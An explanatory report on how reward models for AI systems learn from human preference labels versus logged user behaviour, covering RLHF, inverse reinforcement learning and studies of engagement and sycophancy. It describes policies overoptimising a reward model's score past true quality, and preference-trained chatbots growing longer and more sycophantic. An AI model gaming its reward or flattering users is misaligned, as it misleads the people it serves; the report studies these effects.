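# Biases in reward models trained on behaviour data instead of human preference labels

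## What does a reward model learn from?

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs. Developers train the system by adjusting it so that its outputs earn higher scores. The system being trained is called the *policy* because it is in effect a rule for turning prompts into answers. Reward models are useful for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for success. A program can check a sum but not whether a letter is tactful or an explanation is clear, so developers train a second model to estimate how good people would find the result.

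A reward model's standard for "good" has to come from people, and developers can get it in two ways. They can show people several outputs and ask which is better, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Or they can collect records of what people did without being asked, such as the answers they wrote, the passages they copied, the chats they abandoned and the hearts they clicked. This *behaviour data* costs little and accumulates wherever a product has users. It also misleads in ways that a direct question does not, because someone who copies a paragraph is doing it to get work done rather than to judge its quality.

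### The three steps of RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version of RLHF that most later work builds on. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors.

1. The contractors wrote answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3, an earlier language model, to imitate them on some 13,000 prompts. An example of the task done by a person is a *demonstration*.
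2. For about 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked answers that the model had produced, seeing between four and nine at a time, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. A ranking breaks down into pairs (nine answers make 36), and each pair yields a *preference label*: a judgement between outputs that somebody asked a person to make.
3. The policy answered about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the policy towards the kinds of answer that scored well.

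Labellers preferred the answers of a resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Training has since become much more elaborate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that is still being updated, describes RLHF as one stage among several: leading models go through many rounds of training, and a growing share of the computing power goes to tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Preference data is still used for tone, format and other qualities that are hard to check.

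Step two needs a way to turn "this one is better" into numbers. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score that the reward model gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$. The model then puts the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

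Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points 88%. Training looks for scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which comes to the same as minimising

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the answer the labeller chose and $y_r$ the one she rejected. If the reward model already puts the chosen answer one point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it puts the rejected answer one point ahead, the loss is 1.31, and the correction is correspondingly larger.

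Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A score by itself therefore has no zero point and no unit of quality. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. The labels are relative too. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, the textbook's chapter on labelling, that the chosen answer may be wrong, just less wrong than the rejected one.

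Step three carries a brake. If the policy did nothing but chase the score, it could wander off into odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from which it started, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much their answers differ. It is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the natural logarithm of each answer's probability under $\pi$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. An answer that has become twice as probable adds 0.69 to the total before averaging, and one that the starting model would almost never have given adds far more. A larger $\beta$ penalises this divergence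 more heavily, which keeps the policy closer to the starting model but leaves it less freedom to raise its score.

### Why a rising score can stop meaning rising quality

The brake is there to limit *overoptimisation*, which means raising the reward model's score past the point where true quality stops rising with it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure this carefully. Using human judges to measure true quality at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in their place. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, then optimised against these models while tracking the gold score. Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. Larger reward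 models and more labels reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

Overoptimisation is different from overfitting. A model that overfits has memorised its examples and does badly on new ones by the same metric, whereas a policy that overoptimises gets better at earning the score, even on new prompts. As Lambert puts it, the metric was never quite right.

The KL penalty is popular, but how much it helps is not settled. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked much like stopping early, though they warn that other training settings might give a different result. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) deliberately falsified a quarter of the labels they used to train reward models. With a single such model, a penalty strong enough to stop overoptimisation also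 removed a good part of the policy's gains.

Part of the cause is *distribution shift*, a difference between the outputs a reward model was trained on and those it has to score. In the standard pipeline, the reward model learns from answers produced by the policy from step one. As training continues, the policy's answers become less like those, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) concludes that if the reward model cannot match human preferences exactly, the process may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels on the old answers and unlimited training. Developers therefore like to collect *on-policy data*, which is data about outputs from the current version of the policy. Lambert calls the need for it poorly documented, but notes that several well-known models went through repeated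 stages of collecting it.

More data helps as well, up to a point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of labels can bear. Their answer is that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. In their experiments, which ran from 600 comparisons to 300,000, this curve fitted the peak gold score closely. Logarithms grow slowly: taken at face value, the formula gives only about 40% more gain for 500 times as many comparisons.

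In the same experiments, the researchers also generated labels with random noise, which reversed about a third of them. The pattern still held, though a little less closely, because random errors average out over many labels. Collecting more data doesn't remove errors that always favour the same kind of answer, so a developer with a billion biased behaviour records would get a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

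### Where the training data can come from

Reward models have traditionally learned from preference labels, and *WildReward* (2026) still describes training on large collections of them with the Bradley–Terry loss as standard practice. Most of these labels come from paid workers, but some come from users. For example, OpenAI has at times shown ChatGPT users two answers and asked which they liked better. Their choices are also preference labels because the company asked for them.

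Demonstrations are usually used to train a model by direct imitation, as in step one above. Researchers can also use them to infer the reward that the person seems to have been pursuing, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. This method is closely related to reward modelling, but Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, found that writing on RLHF seldom mentions it. They attribute this mainly to the way RLHF was made to work through engineering.

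*User reactions* are anything a user does after seeing an output. Many are passive traces of people acting for their own ends, such as copying a passage, asking for a new answer, closing the tab or typing something angry. Others are volunteered ratings, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, where the user judges the output but chooses whether to rate it at all. Some reactions are close to preference labels. For example, the image generator Midjourney shows several pictures for each prompt, and according to Lambert, companies of this kind train on which one the user selects. The user sees all the options, as a labeller would, but picks the picture she wants to have.

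Interest in learning from user reactions has grown because human preference labels are expensive. *WildReward* trains a reward model directly on ordinary conversations between users and chatbots, without preference pairs. The paper argues that earlier work fell short by stopping at a classifier, which only sorts answers into satisfying and unsatisfying, when a reward model needs to rank them.

The last source is a model's own ratings. Calvin University's course notes, *Training Pipeline*, summarise the best-known version, Anthropic's Constitutional AI. People write a set of principles once, the model rates its own outputs against them, and the ratings are used to train it. Nobody has to label individual answers, but the rating model's biases carry over. The companies behind the newest models have not disclosed how far they rely on such ratings and how far on human ones.

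"No human intervenes" can therefore mean two different things. When a model is the judge, people write the principles and the model makes the individual judgements. With behaviour data, every record describes something a person did, such as writing, copying or leaving, but the developer never asked that person for a judgement. The rest of this report uses the phrase in the second sense.

### A preference label beside a log entry

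Suppose a developer has a preference label for an answer and a log entry showing whether the user copied that answer. The two records differ in four ways.

| | Preference label | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person see both options? | Yes, answers to the same prompt side by side | Usually not; she saw one answer |
| Who chose what she saw? | The developer, who drew answers for comparison | The deployed policy, on a prompt the user brought |
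| Was there an instruction? | Written guidelines, training, someone to ask | None |
| Is silence possible? | Rarely, and it shows up as a skip | Yes, it is the normal case |

Seeing both options matters because the Bradley–Terry loss depends on the difference between two answers' reward scores. When a labeller compares two answers to one prompt, the topic, the difficulty and her mood are the same for both. Two log entries normally come from different users with different prompts. If one user copied an answer and the other didn't, the answers may differ in quality, or the users may have had different tasks.

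The answers users see limit what a reward model can learn from their behaviour. A log only covers answers the deployed policy tends to give, shown to people who already use the product. With preference labels, a developer can study an unusual kind of answer by generating examples and having people compare them.

The instructions given to labellers determine what a preference label means. Ouyang and colleagues trained their contractors, wrote detailed guidelines for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. They told labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Changing a few sentences in the guidelines thus changed what "better" meant. Developers can't give users such guidelines, so users copy answers for their own reasons.

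Preference labels are a useful but imperfect standard of comparison for behaviour data. Instructed labellers did not write the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they may misread what the user wanted, whereas a user who copies an answer into a report knows what she needed it for. Labellers also disagree. In that project, two labellers agreed about 73% of the time, and Coste and colleagues give 60 to 75% as the usual range. Labels also have systematic biases, including towards long answers and flattery.

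Human preference labels and behaviour data differ most when people give no feedback. Labellers could skip a prompt whose meaning was very unclear, and the developer knew when they did. But most chatbot users read an answer and do nothing that a log would show, whether or not they liked it.

### What a copied answer records

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, put the problem of silence into a short formula. Their team, drawn largely from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and Peking University, writes

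$$Y = Y^* \times T.$$

All three variables are either 0 or 1. The log records $Y$, which is 1 if the user copied the answer. The developer wants to know $Y^*$, which is 1 if the answer satisfied the user. $T$ is 1 if the user is in a position or mood to act on her satisfaction. Because the formula multiplies $Y^*$ by $T$, the log records a copy only when both are 1.

When a developer logs whether users copy an answer, there are four kinds of user. The first is satisfied and copies the answer. The second is satisfied but only reads it on the screen. The third gets a bad answer but would have copied a good one, and the fourth gets a bad answer and would not have copied a good one either. The log records no copy for the last three, so these cases look the same in the data. A developer who counts every uncopied answer as a failure therefore produces *false negatives*, which are satisfying answers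 counted as bad because the user did not copy them.

If satisfied users copied every kind of answer equally often, the damage would be slight. All copy rates would shrink by the same factor and the order of the answers would survive. They don't. Wang and colleagues contrast factual questions, where people copy a good answer into their notes, with open-ended conversation, where they hardly ever copy anything. The probability that a user reacts visibly to an output, given that she is satisfied with it, is the *action propensity*, and averaging the formula over many users gives

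$$\text{copy rate} = \text{share satisfied} \times \text{action propensity}.$$

Take a single prompt, say a question about why a program crashes, and two possible answers. One is a corrected block of code. It satisfies 60% of users, and half of those copy it. The other is an explanation of the mistake. It satisfies 80%, but only a tenth of those copy it, since they have understood the point and can fix the program themselves. With 100 users for each answer:

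| | Code block | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 60 | 80 |
| Satisfied and copied | 30 | 8 |
| Satisfied, did not copy | 30 | 72 |
| Not satisfied | 40 | 20 |
| Copy rate | 30% | 8% |
| Satisfied share of those who did not copy | 43% | 78% |

A reward model trained on copying scores the code block nearly four times as high as the explanation, although the explanation is the better answer. Doing nothing is a poor sign of failure here, since more than three quarters of the users who did nothing with the explanation were happy with it (last row). The explanation would have the higher copy rate only if more than 37.5% of satisfied readers copied it, instead of 10%.

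Suppose a policy trained on that score starts out giving each answer half the time, so that 70% of users are satisfied and 19% copy. Training pushes it towards the code block until only 60% are satisfied but 30% copy, which the dashboard would show as a large improvement. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality rose for a while before it fell, whereas on this prompt it falls from the first step.

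Preference labels would have given the opposite ranking. Suppose labellers see both answers and share the users' standards. They pick the answer that satisfies them if only one does, and otherwise toss a coin. If satisfaction with one answer is independent of satisfaction with the other, the explanation wins 60% of the comparisons, which puts it about 0.4 points ahead on the Bradley–Terry scale. This lead is small but has the right sign, and it becomes easier to detect with more labels. Collecting more log entries would only make the estimates of the 30% and the 8% more precise.

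The formula is a simplification. It assumes that people copy only answers that satisfied them, but a programmer may copy broken code to search for the error message. It also leaves out visible reactions to bad answers, such as a thumbs-down or an angry reply. For copies and hearts, it is still accurate enough to show the problem. Anyone who knew the action propensities could divide by them to recover the share of satisfied readers. A rate of 30% divided by one half gives 60%, and 8% divided by one tenth gives 80%. But the log contains only the product of satisfaction and propensity. A copy rate of 8% could come from an explanation that satisfied 80 readers in 100, a tenth of whom copied it, or from one that satisfied 8 readers in 100, all of whom copied it.

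## Can recorded actions alone show what people want?

A copy rate reflects both satisfaction and readiness to copy, and any attempt to infer what people want from what they do faces a similar problem. A person's actions depend on what she wants, how carefully she chooses, how far ahead she looks and whether she is acting on impulse. Behaviour data shows only the combined result. Economists call inferring wants from choices *revealed preference*, and the corresponding field in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

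### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, started from the easiest case, a person who always acts optimally. The researcher knows which situations she can be in, which actions are open to her and what each action leads to. The task is to find a reward function under which her behaviour earns the highest possible total,

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

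Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value.

A reward of zero everywhere, or any other constant, makes all behaviour optimal because no action could have earned more than the one the person took. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and proposed choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they also added a penalty that pushes the reward to zero in all but a few situations. These rules produce a single answer, but the choice reflects the researcher's preference for tidy rewards rather than the person's behaviour.

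Many different rewards still fit the same actions after the constants are removed. Multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change behaviour, and reward can also be shifted from one moment to another. Suppose a student can go straight to the solution of a problem or read a hint first, and she reads the hint. The hint may be worth 1 point to her and everything else 0. Alternatively, reading the hint may be worth 901 points and moving on from it to the solution −1,000. If her discount factor is 0.9, the route through the hint is worth 901 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 1 point in the second case too, so she behaves the same way.

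Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, distinguish two uses of inverse reinforcement learning. A false reward is acceptable when a developer only wants a machine to imitate an expert, provided that it produces the right behaviour, but not when the developer wants to know what the expert was trying to achieve. Reward models belong with the second use because they have to score outputs that nobody has yet reacted to.

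### The assumption about how people choose

Real people make mistakes, so most IRL methods assume that they choose well on the whole, with some noise. The standard version is the Boltzmann model. For two options it puts the probability of choosing $A$ at

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_A - r_B)\big).$$

The number $\beta$ measures rationality (it is unrelated to the $\beta$ that weights the KL penalty in RLHF). Someone with a very large $\beta$ nearly always takes the better option. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and with a negative $\beta$ she tends to take what she values less. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the Bradley–Terry formula that developers fit to preference labels. When an action has later consequences, the expected total reward that follows it replaces $r$.

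Suppose a log shows someone choosing $A$ over $B$ 73% of the time. The formula then gives $\beta\,(r_A - r_B) = 1$, which many combinations of $\beta$ and $r_A - r_B$ satisfy.

| Assumed rationality $\beta$ | Inferred reward gap $r_A - r_B$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| −1 | −1 |

Every row predicts the same 73%, so further observations can't favour one row over another.

The ambiguity is fairly mild among positive values of $\beta$. Skalse and Abate cite a proof from their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), that a wrong value of $\beta$ changes the scale of the rewards but not the ranking of courses of action. The scale does matter in RLHF, where doubling every score has the same effect as halving the weight of the KL penalty. The proof also assumes that $\beta$ is the same for every choice. Suppose a user chooses carefully when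 she works ($\beta = 1$) and carelessly when she chats ($\beta = 0.5$). At work she picks $A$ over $B$ 73% of the time, and in a chat she picks $C$ over $B$ 65% of the time. The true gaps in reward are 1 between $A$ and $B$ and about 1.24 between $C$ and $B$, so she values $C$ more than $A$. A reward model that assumes the same $\beta$ for both settings would wrongly rank $A$ above $C$.

The Boltzmann model also assumes that mistakes are random. A chess novice who loses her knight to the same trap in every game is making a systematic mistake, but under any positive $\beta$ the model treats her moves as evidence that she wants to lose the knight.

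### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

The last row of the table looks implausible, since hardly anyone consistently chooses what she likes less. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a method can't reliably rule out such explanations by choosing the simplest one.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases and limitations. A researcher can learn only that $p(R) = \pi$ from her observed behaviour $\pi$. Any reward function can meet this condition, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. The problem doesn't come from a shortage of data, since they assume the observer knows exactly how the person behaves in every situation.

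For simplicity they use the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, a measure known as Kolmogorov complexity. Three absurd accounts of a person then do very well:

- She wants nothing, and acts as she does anyway.
- She wants to perform exactly the actions she performs, and never looks beyond the next one.
- She wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always picks the worst option available.

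In any correct account, running the planner on the reward must reproduce the behaviour, so the account can't be much shorter than a bare description of that behaviour. Each of the absurd accounts consists of that description plus a line or two of code, so it is about as short as an account can be. Similar reasoning applies to the sign of the reward. Negating the true reward and having the true planner reverse the sign before acting adds only a few characters to the program, which then describes a person who wants the opposite.

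Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any account people would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones. A reasonable account would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument, so a record of behaviour can't show which account is reasonable. The argument about the sign is firmer because it doesn't depend on any view of human psychology. It does depend on measuring length in an ordinary programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true account is a single character.

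People work out each other's wishes every day, and often agree on what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what someone is likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they did not get from observation alone. A developer who decides that a copied answer is a good answer makes such an assumption.

### When the assumption is slightly wrong

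Skalse and Abate showed that a nearly correct choice model does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all courses of action in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. Unrelated reward functions score about 0.5. For the standard choice models, Skalse and Abate proved that an error in the assumed discount factor, however small, removes any guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 away from the true one.

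For example, the student with the hint has a real discount factor of 0.90, so her behaviour fits both a reward of 1 point and a reward of 901 points followed by a loss of 1,000. Suppose a developer assumes her discount factor is 0.91. Under the first reward, reading the hint is still worth 1 point. Under the second, it is worth 901 − 910 = −9 points, so she should skip it. The developer cannot tell from the data which reward is correct, even though the two now lead to opposite actions.

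A mistake about what actions lead to has the same effect. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, on which someone who steps right ends up directly right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 point for each of these moves. Another could give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both functions reverse the signs for steps to the left, they fit the same behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first function rewards moving right and the second rewards moving left.

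A small error in recording someone's actions can also reverse the inferred reward if her preferences are very weak, because she would act almost the same with the opposite preferences. Under the Boltzmann model, excluding weak preferences still doesn't guarantee that small recording errors cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

These are worst-case results. A single contrived pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee, even if it is unrealistic, as few students would value a hint at 901 points. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the search to plausible rewards might restore some guarantees, as long as the true reward is among them. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of how people choose led to large errors, but the errors shrank as the models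 improved. The theorems therefore show that accuracy can't be guaranteed in general, but not that every inference from behaviour fails.

Researchers have tried to improve models of human choice in two ways. Some build in known tendencies, such as risk aversion or *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people favour immediate rewards far more than a constant discount factor would predict. Others try to learn the model from data, which Shah and colleagues found difficult in practice. Skalse and Abate doubt that any realistic model will ever be free of error.

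### Choices that people do not endorse

Hyperbolic discounting describes people who do things they would rather not do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate this with a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that she loves crisps and refill the bowl, though she may be hoping that somebody will take it away.

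Their mathematical model applies this to an online platform that sincerely wants to benefit its users but sees only how long they stay. A user goes through a series of items. While she still wants to be there, each item is worth $v$ to her on average, and the same time spent elsewhere would be worth 1. After each item she still wants more with probability $q$. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her, but she doesn't always leave. With probability $p$ an item catches her impulsive side and she moves on to the next without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the *moreishness* of the content. The wanted part of a session lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average and the unwanted part $p/(1-p)$, so

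$$\text{items viewed} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{net benefit} = \frac{v-1}{1-q} - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the net benefit would be negative, the user foresees this and stays away altogether. With $v = 2$ and $q = 0.8$ the formulas give:

| Moreishness $p$ | Items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

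As a platform makes its content steadily more moreish, sessions double in length while the user's benefit falls to zero, and then the user leaves without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when only moreishness varies, the longest sessions always occur at zero benefit. Another platform could also reach ten items per session by offering content that holds the user's genuine interest for longer. With sustained interest of $q = 0.9$ and moreishness of $p = 0$, her benefit from those ten items is 10. Session length alone can't distinguish the two platforms.

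Engagement can mislead even when users aren't acting on impulse. For example, a long series of instructional videos keeps people watching longer than one short video that solves their problem. But Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit when little of the content is moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Their model also makes a normative assumption of the sort Armstrong and Mindermann describe, that the wishes of the user's forward-looking side are the ones that count.

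In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared behaviour with stated wishes on Twitter. They recruited 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each user. The algorithm predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent on a tweet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

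Overall, users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better than recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger (0.47 standard deviations), and its political tweets contained more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). In Twitter's own A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the platform.

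The small positive figure suggests that engagement carries some information about what people want. The negative figure shows that, for one kind of content, engagement can indicate the opposite of what people want while looking acceptable on average. The researchers found this by asking the participants. The evidence is limited because the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and because Milli and colleagues observed them at one moment rather than over months.

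Relying on what people said they wanted also had drawbacks. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and kept the ten that person said they most wanted. These tweets contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's selection. But most of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while the share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same.

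### Answers need interpreting too

Defenders of behaviour data can correctly point out that giving a preference label is also an action, and that developers interpret it with a choice model too. The Bradley–Terry formula is the Boltzmann model with $\beta$ set to 1. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) build a general theory on this point. They treat demonstrations, comparisons, pushing a robot away and even switching it off as choices a person makes in light of some reward, often without meaning to communicate anything.

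To interpret a choice, one must know what the person was choosing between. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that a wrong assumption about the options can be catastrophic. Developers know the options behind a preference label, but when a user copies a paragraph, developers have to guess whether she would otherwise have retyped it, taken a screenshot or asked for another version.

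Even with known options, the developer must decide what people are comparing. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied labels on pairs of short clips of a machine at work. Most earlier research had assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher *partial return*, the sum of the rewards earned during the clip. Knox and colleagues proposed that people prefer the clip with less *regret*, meaning that its actions come closer to the best available ones. Where actions have predictable results,

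$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big(\text{rewards in the clip} + V(\text{end})\big),$$

where $V$ is the total reward still obtainable from a given position by acting optimally.

One example compares two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car starts out close to crashing and escapes with a scrape. If a scrape loses 1 point and the coming crash loses 50, the first clip has a partial return of 0 and the second has −1, so the partial-return model gives a 73% chance that people prefer the first clip. However, the first clip has a regret of 0 − (0 − 50) = 50, while the second has a regret of −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0, because a scrape was the best outcome still possible. The regret model therefore predicts that practically everyone prefers the second clip.

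In tests with human labels on a simple grid task, the regret model predicted people's choices better than the partial return model and led to better-behaved policies. Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited labels generated by the regret model identify a reward function with the same optimal behaviour as the true one, whereas labels generated by the partial return model sometimes don't. The choice of model matters less when a labeller compares two complete chatbot answers to one prompt. The two models give the same result when both clips begin in the same position, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, and this comparison roughly meets those conditions. The models can differ when the labeller judges one turn of a longer conversation or a few steps of an agent's work.

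Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the quality of a decision or the desirability of its outcome, and that training or the design of the labelling screen can influence which they judge. A developer who asks for labels can therefore bring the labellers closer to the choice model she intends to use. She can also ask directly about what she wants to know, as Milli and colleagues did by asking users what they wanted to see. Most platforms have too little survey data to replace engagement data, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check it. If reported satisfaction first rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop consuming.

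Asking people what they prefer does not fully reveal what they want either. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that the standard model is too simple for answers as well as for observed actions, because people differ in expertise, respond to context and change over time. A bias that labellers share, such as a liking for long answers, is indistinguishable in the data from a real preference. In principle, the data cannot even determine the sign of the reward, because a labeller who reliably chose the worse answer would leave the same record as one with the opposite tastes. Developers rule that out by assuming that people mostly answer questions sincerely. This too is a normative assumption, though a much safer one than assuming that people mostly click on what they would, on reflection, want to see.

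## How do behaviour-trained and label-trained reward models compare?

Labellers' answers can mislead a reward model even when they are sincere, because labellers favour length and flattery and are usually not the product's users. If reward models trained on users' reactions could match those trained on labels, developers would save the cost of labelling and might avoid some of labellers' biases.

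### What labellers reward

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied labels from people who had written their own prompts, which avoids the common fault of having people rate answers to someone else's prompts. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and rated the answers. The researchers used these ratings to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In 2025, 530 of the same people talked to four models without knowing which was which: the original, a version trained on everybody's ratings, a version that also adapted to each person's own ratings, and a model that received a description of the person in its prompt.

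Participants preferred the trained versions. The version trained on everybody's ratings had 1.6 times the original's odds of being ranked first. This was partly because the trained versions wrote longer answers, although the researchers had told the chatbots of 2023 to stay under 50 words. An extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant picked an opening answer by 1.57. Among four otherwise equal answers, one 100 characters longer than the rest would be picked 34% of the time instead of 25%.

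A language model also graded the answers from 1 to 10 for several traits. With length held constant, each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher on the participants' 100-point scale. The figure was 2.3 points for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and 1.1 for acting like a friend rather than a tool. These are correlations, and specific answers may well deserve their higher ratings, but rewarding sycophancy is harder to defend. Training on the ratings had raised all three traits by roughly half a point.

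Labels are also inconsistent. In the same experiment, participants ranked the four models and then rated them, and the top-ranked model also got the highest rating only 68.8% of the time. Different people agree even less on some tasks. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), pairs of experienced crowdworkers checked answers against the internet and scored them. The rank correlation between two workers' overall scores was 0.25 for one set of answers and 0.35 for another, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The test used only 30 prompts, so these figures are rough. In another part of the study, workers compared the current answer in a conversation with the previous one and preferred the current one 70% of the time.

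Collecting more labels can average out random disagreement, but not a difference between the people who label and the people who use the product. Kirk and colleagues cite an analysis by Movva and colleagues in which Reddit users rewarded informality while the 2023 participants marked it down. A reward model trained on one group's preferences would consistently misjudge informality for the other group.

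In theory, labels aren't automatically better either. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines two kinds of label, ratings on an absolute scale and comparisons between answers. If a harsh rater scores answers of true quality 0.1 and 0.3 as 0.01 and 0.09, the gap between them shrinks from 0.2 to 0.08, so noise hides it more easily. When ratings have this kind of extreme bias, comparisons have better theoretical guarantees. Ji and colleagues found that comparisons have no provable advantage when both kinds of label carry equally strong bias.

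By the same logic, behaviour data could work better than labels if it were less biased. But the theory assumes that bias stretches or squeezes the scale without changing the order of the answers. The earlier copying example violates that assumption, because the code block had the higher copy rate but the explanation satisfied more people.

### Turning users' replies into scores

*WildReward*, published by a team at Tsinghua University in February 2026, tested behaviour data directly. The team used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and looked at what users wrote after each answer. Of 10,000 sampled follow-up messages, 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Few users click rating buttons either. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that 1–3% of users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Meta has trained a reward model on hearts that users chose to give,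 which also come from a similarly small minority.

When the team read 200 of the messages themselves, they found that 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. The rest were relevant follow-up questions, which can be a sign of interest. The team therefore sorted messages into five levels:

| Level | What the user's message does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | Says the answer is wrong or misses the question | 1 |
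| Error correction | Points out a mistake or a forgotten requirement | 2 |
| Neutral ambiguity | Moves on without a clear reaction | none |
| Positive engagement | Builds on the answer with evident interest | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | Thanks the model or says the problem is solved | 4 |

They dropped most neutral cases and kept 186,000 instances, each consisting of a conversation, an answer and a score.

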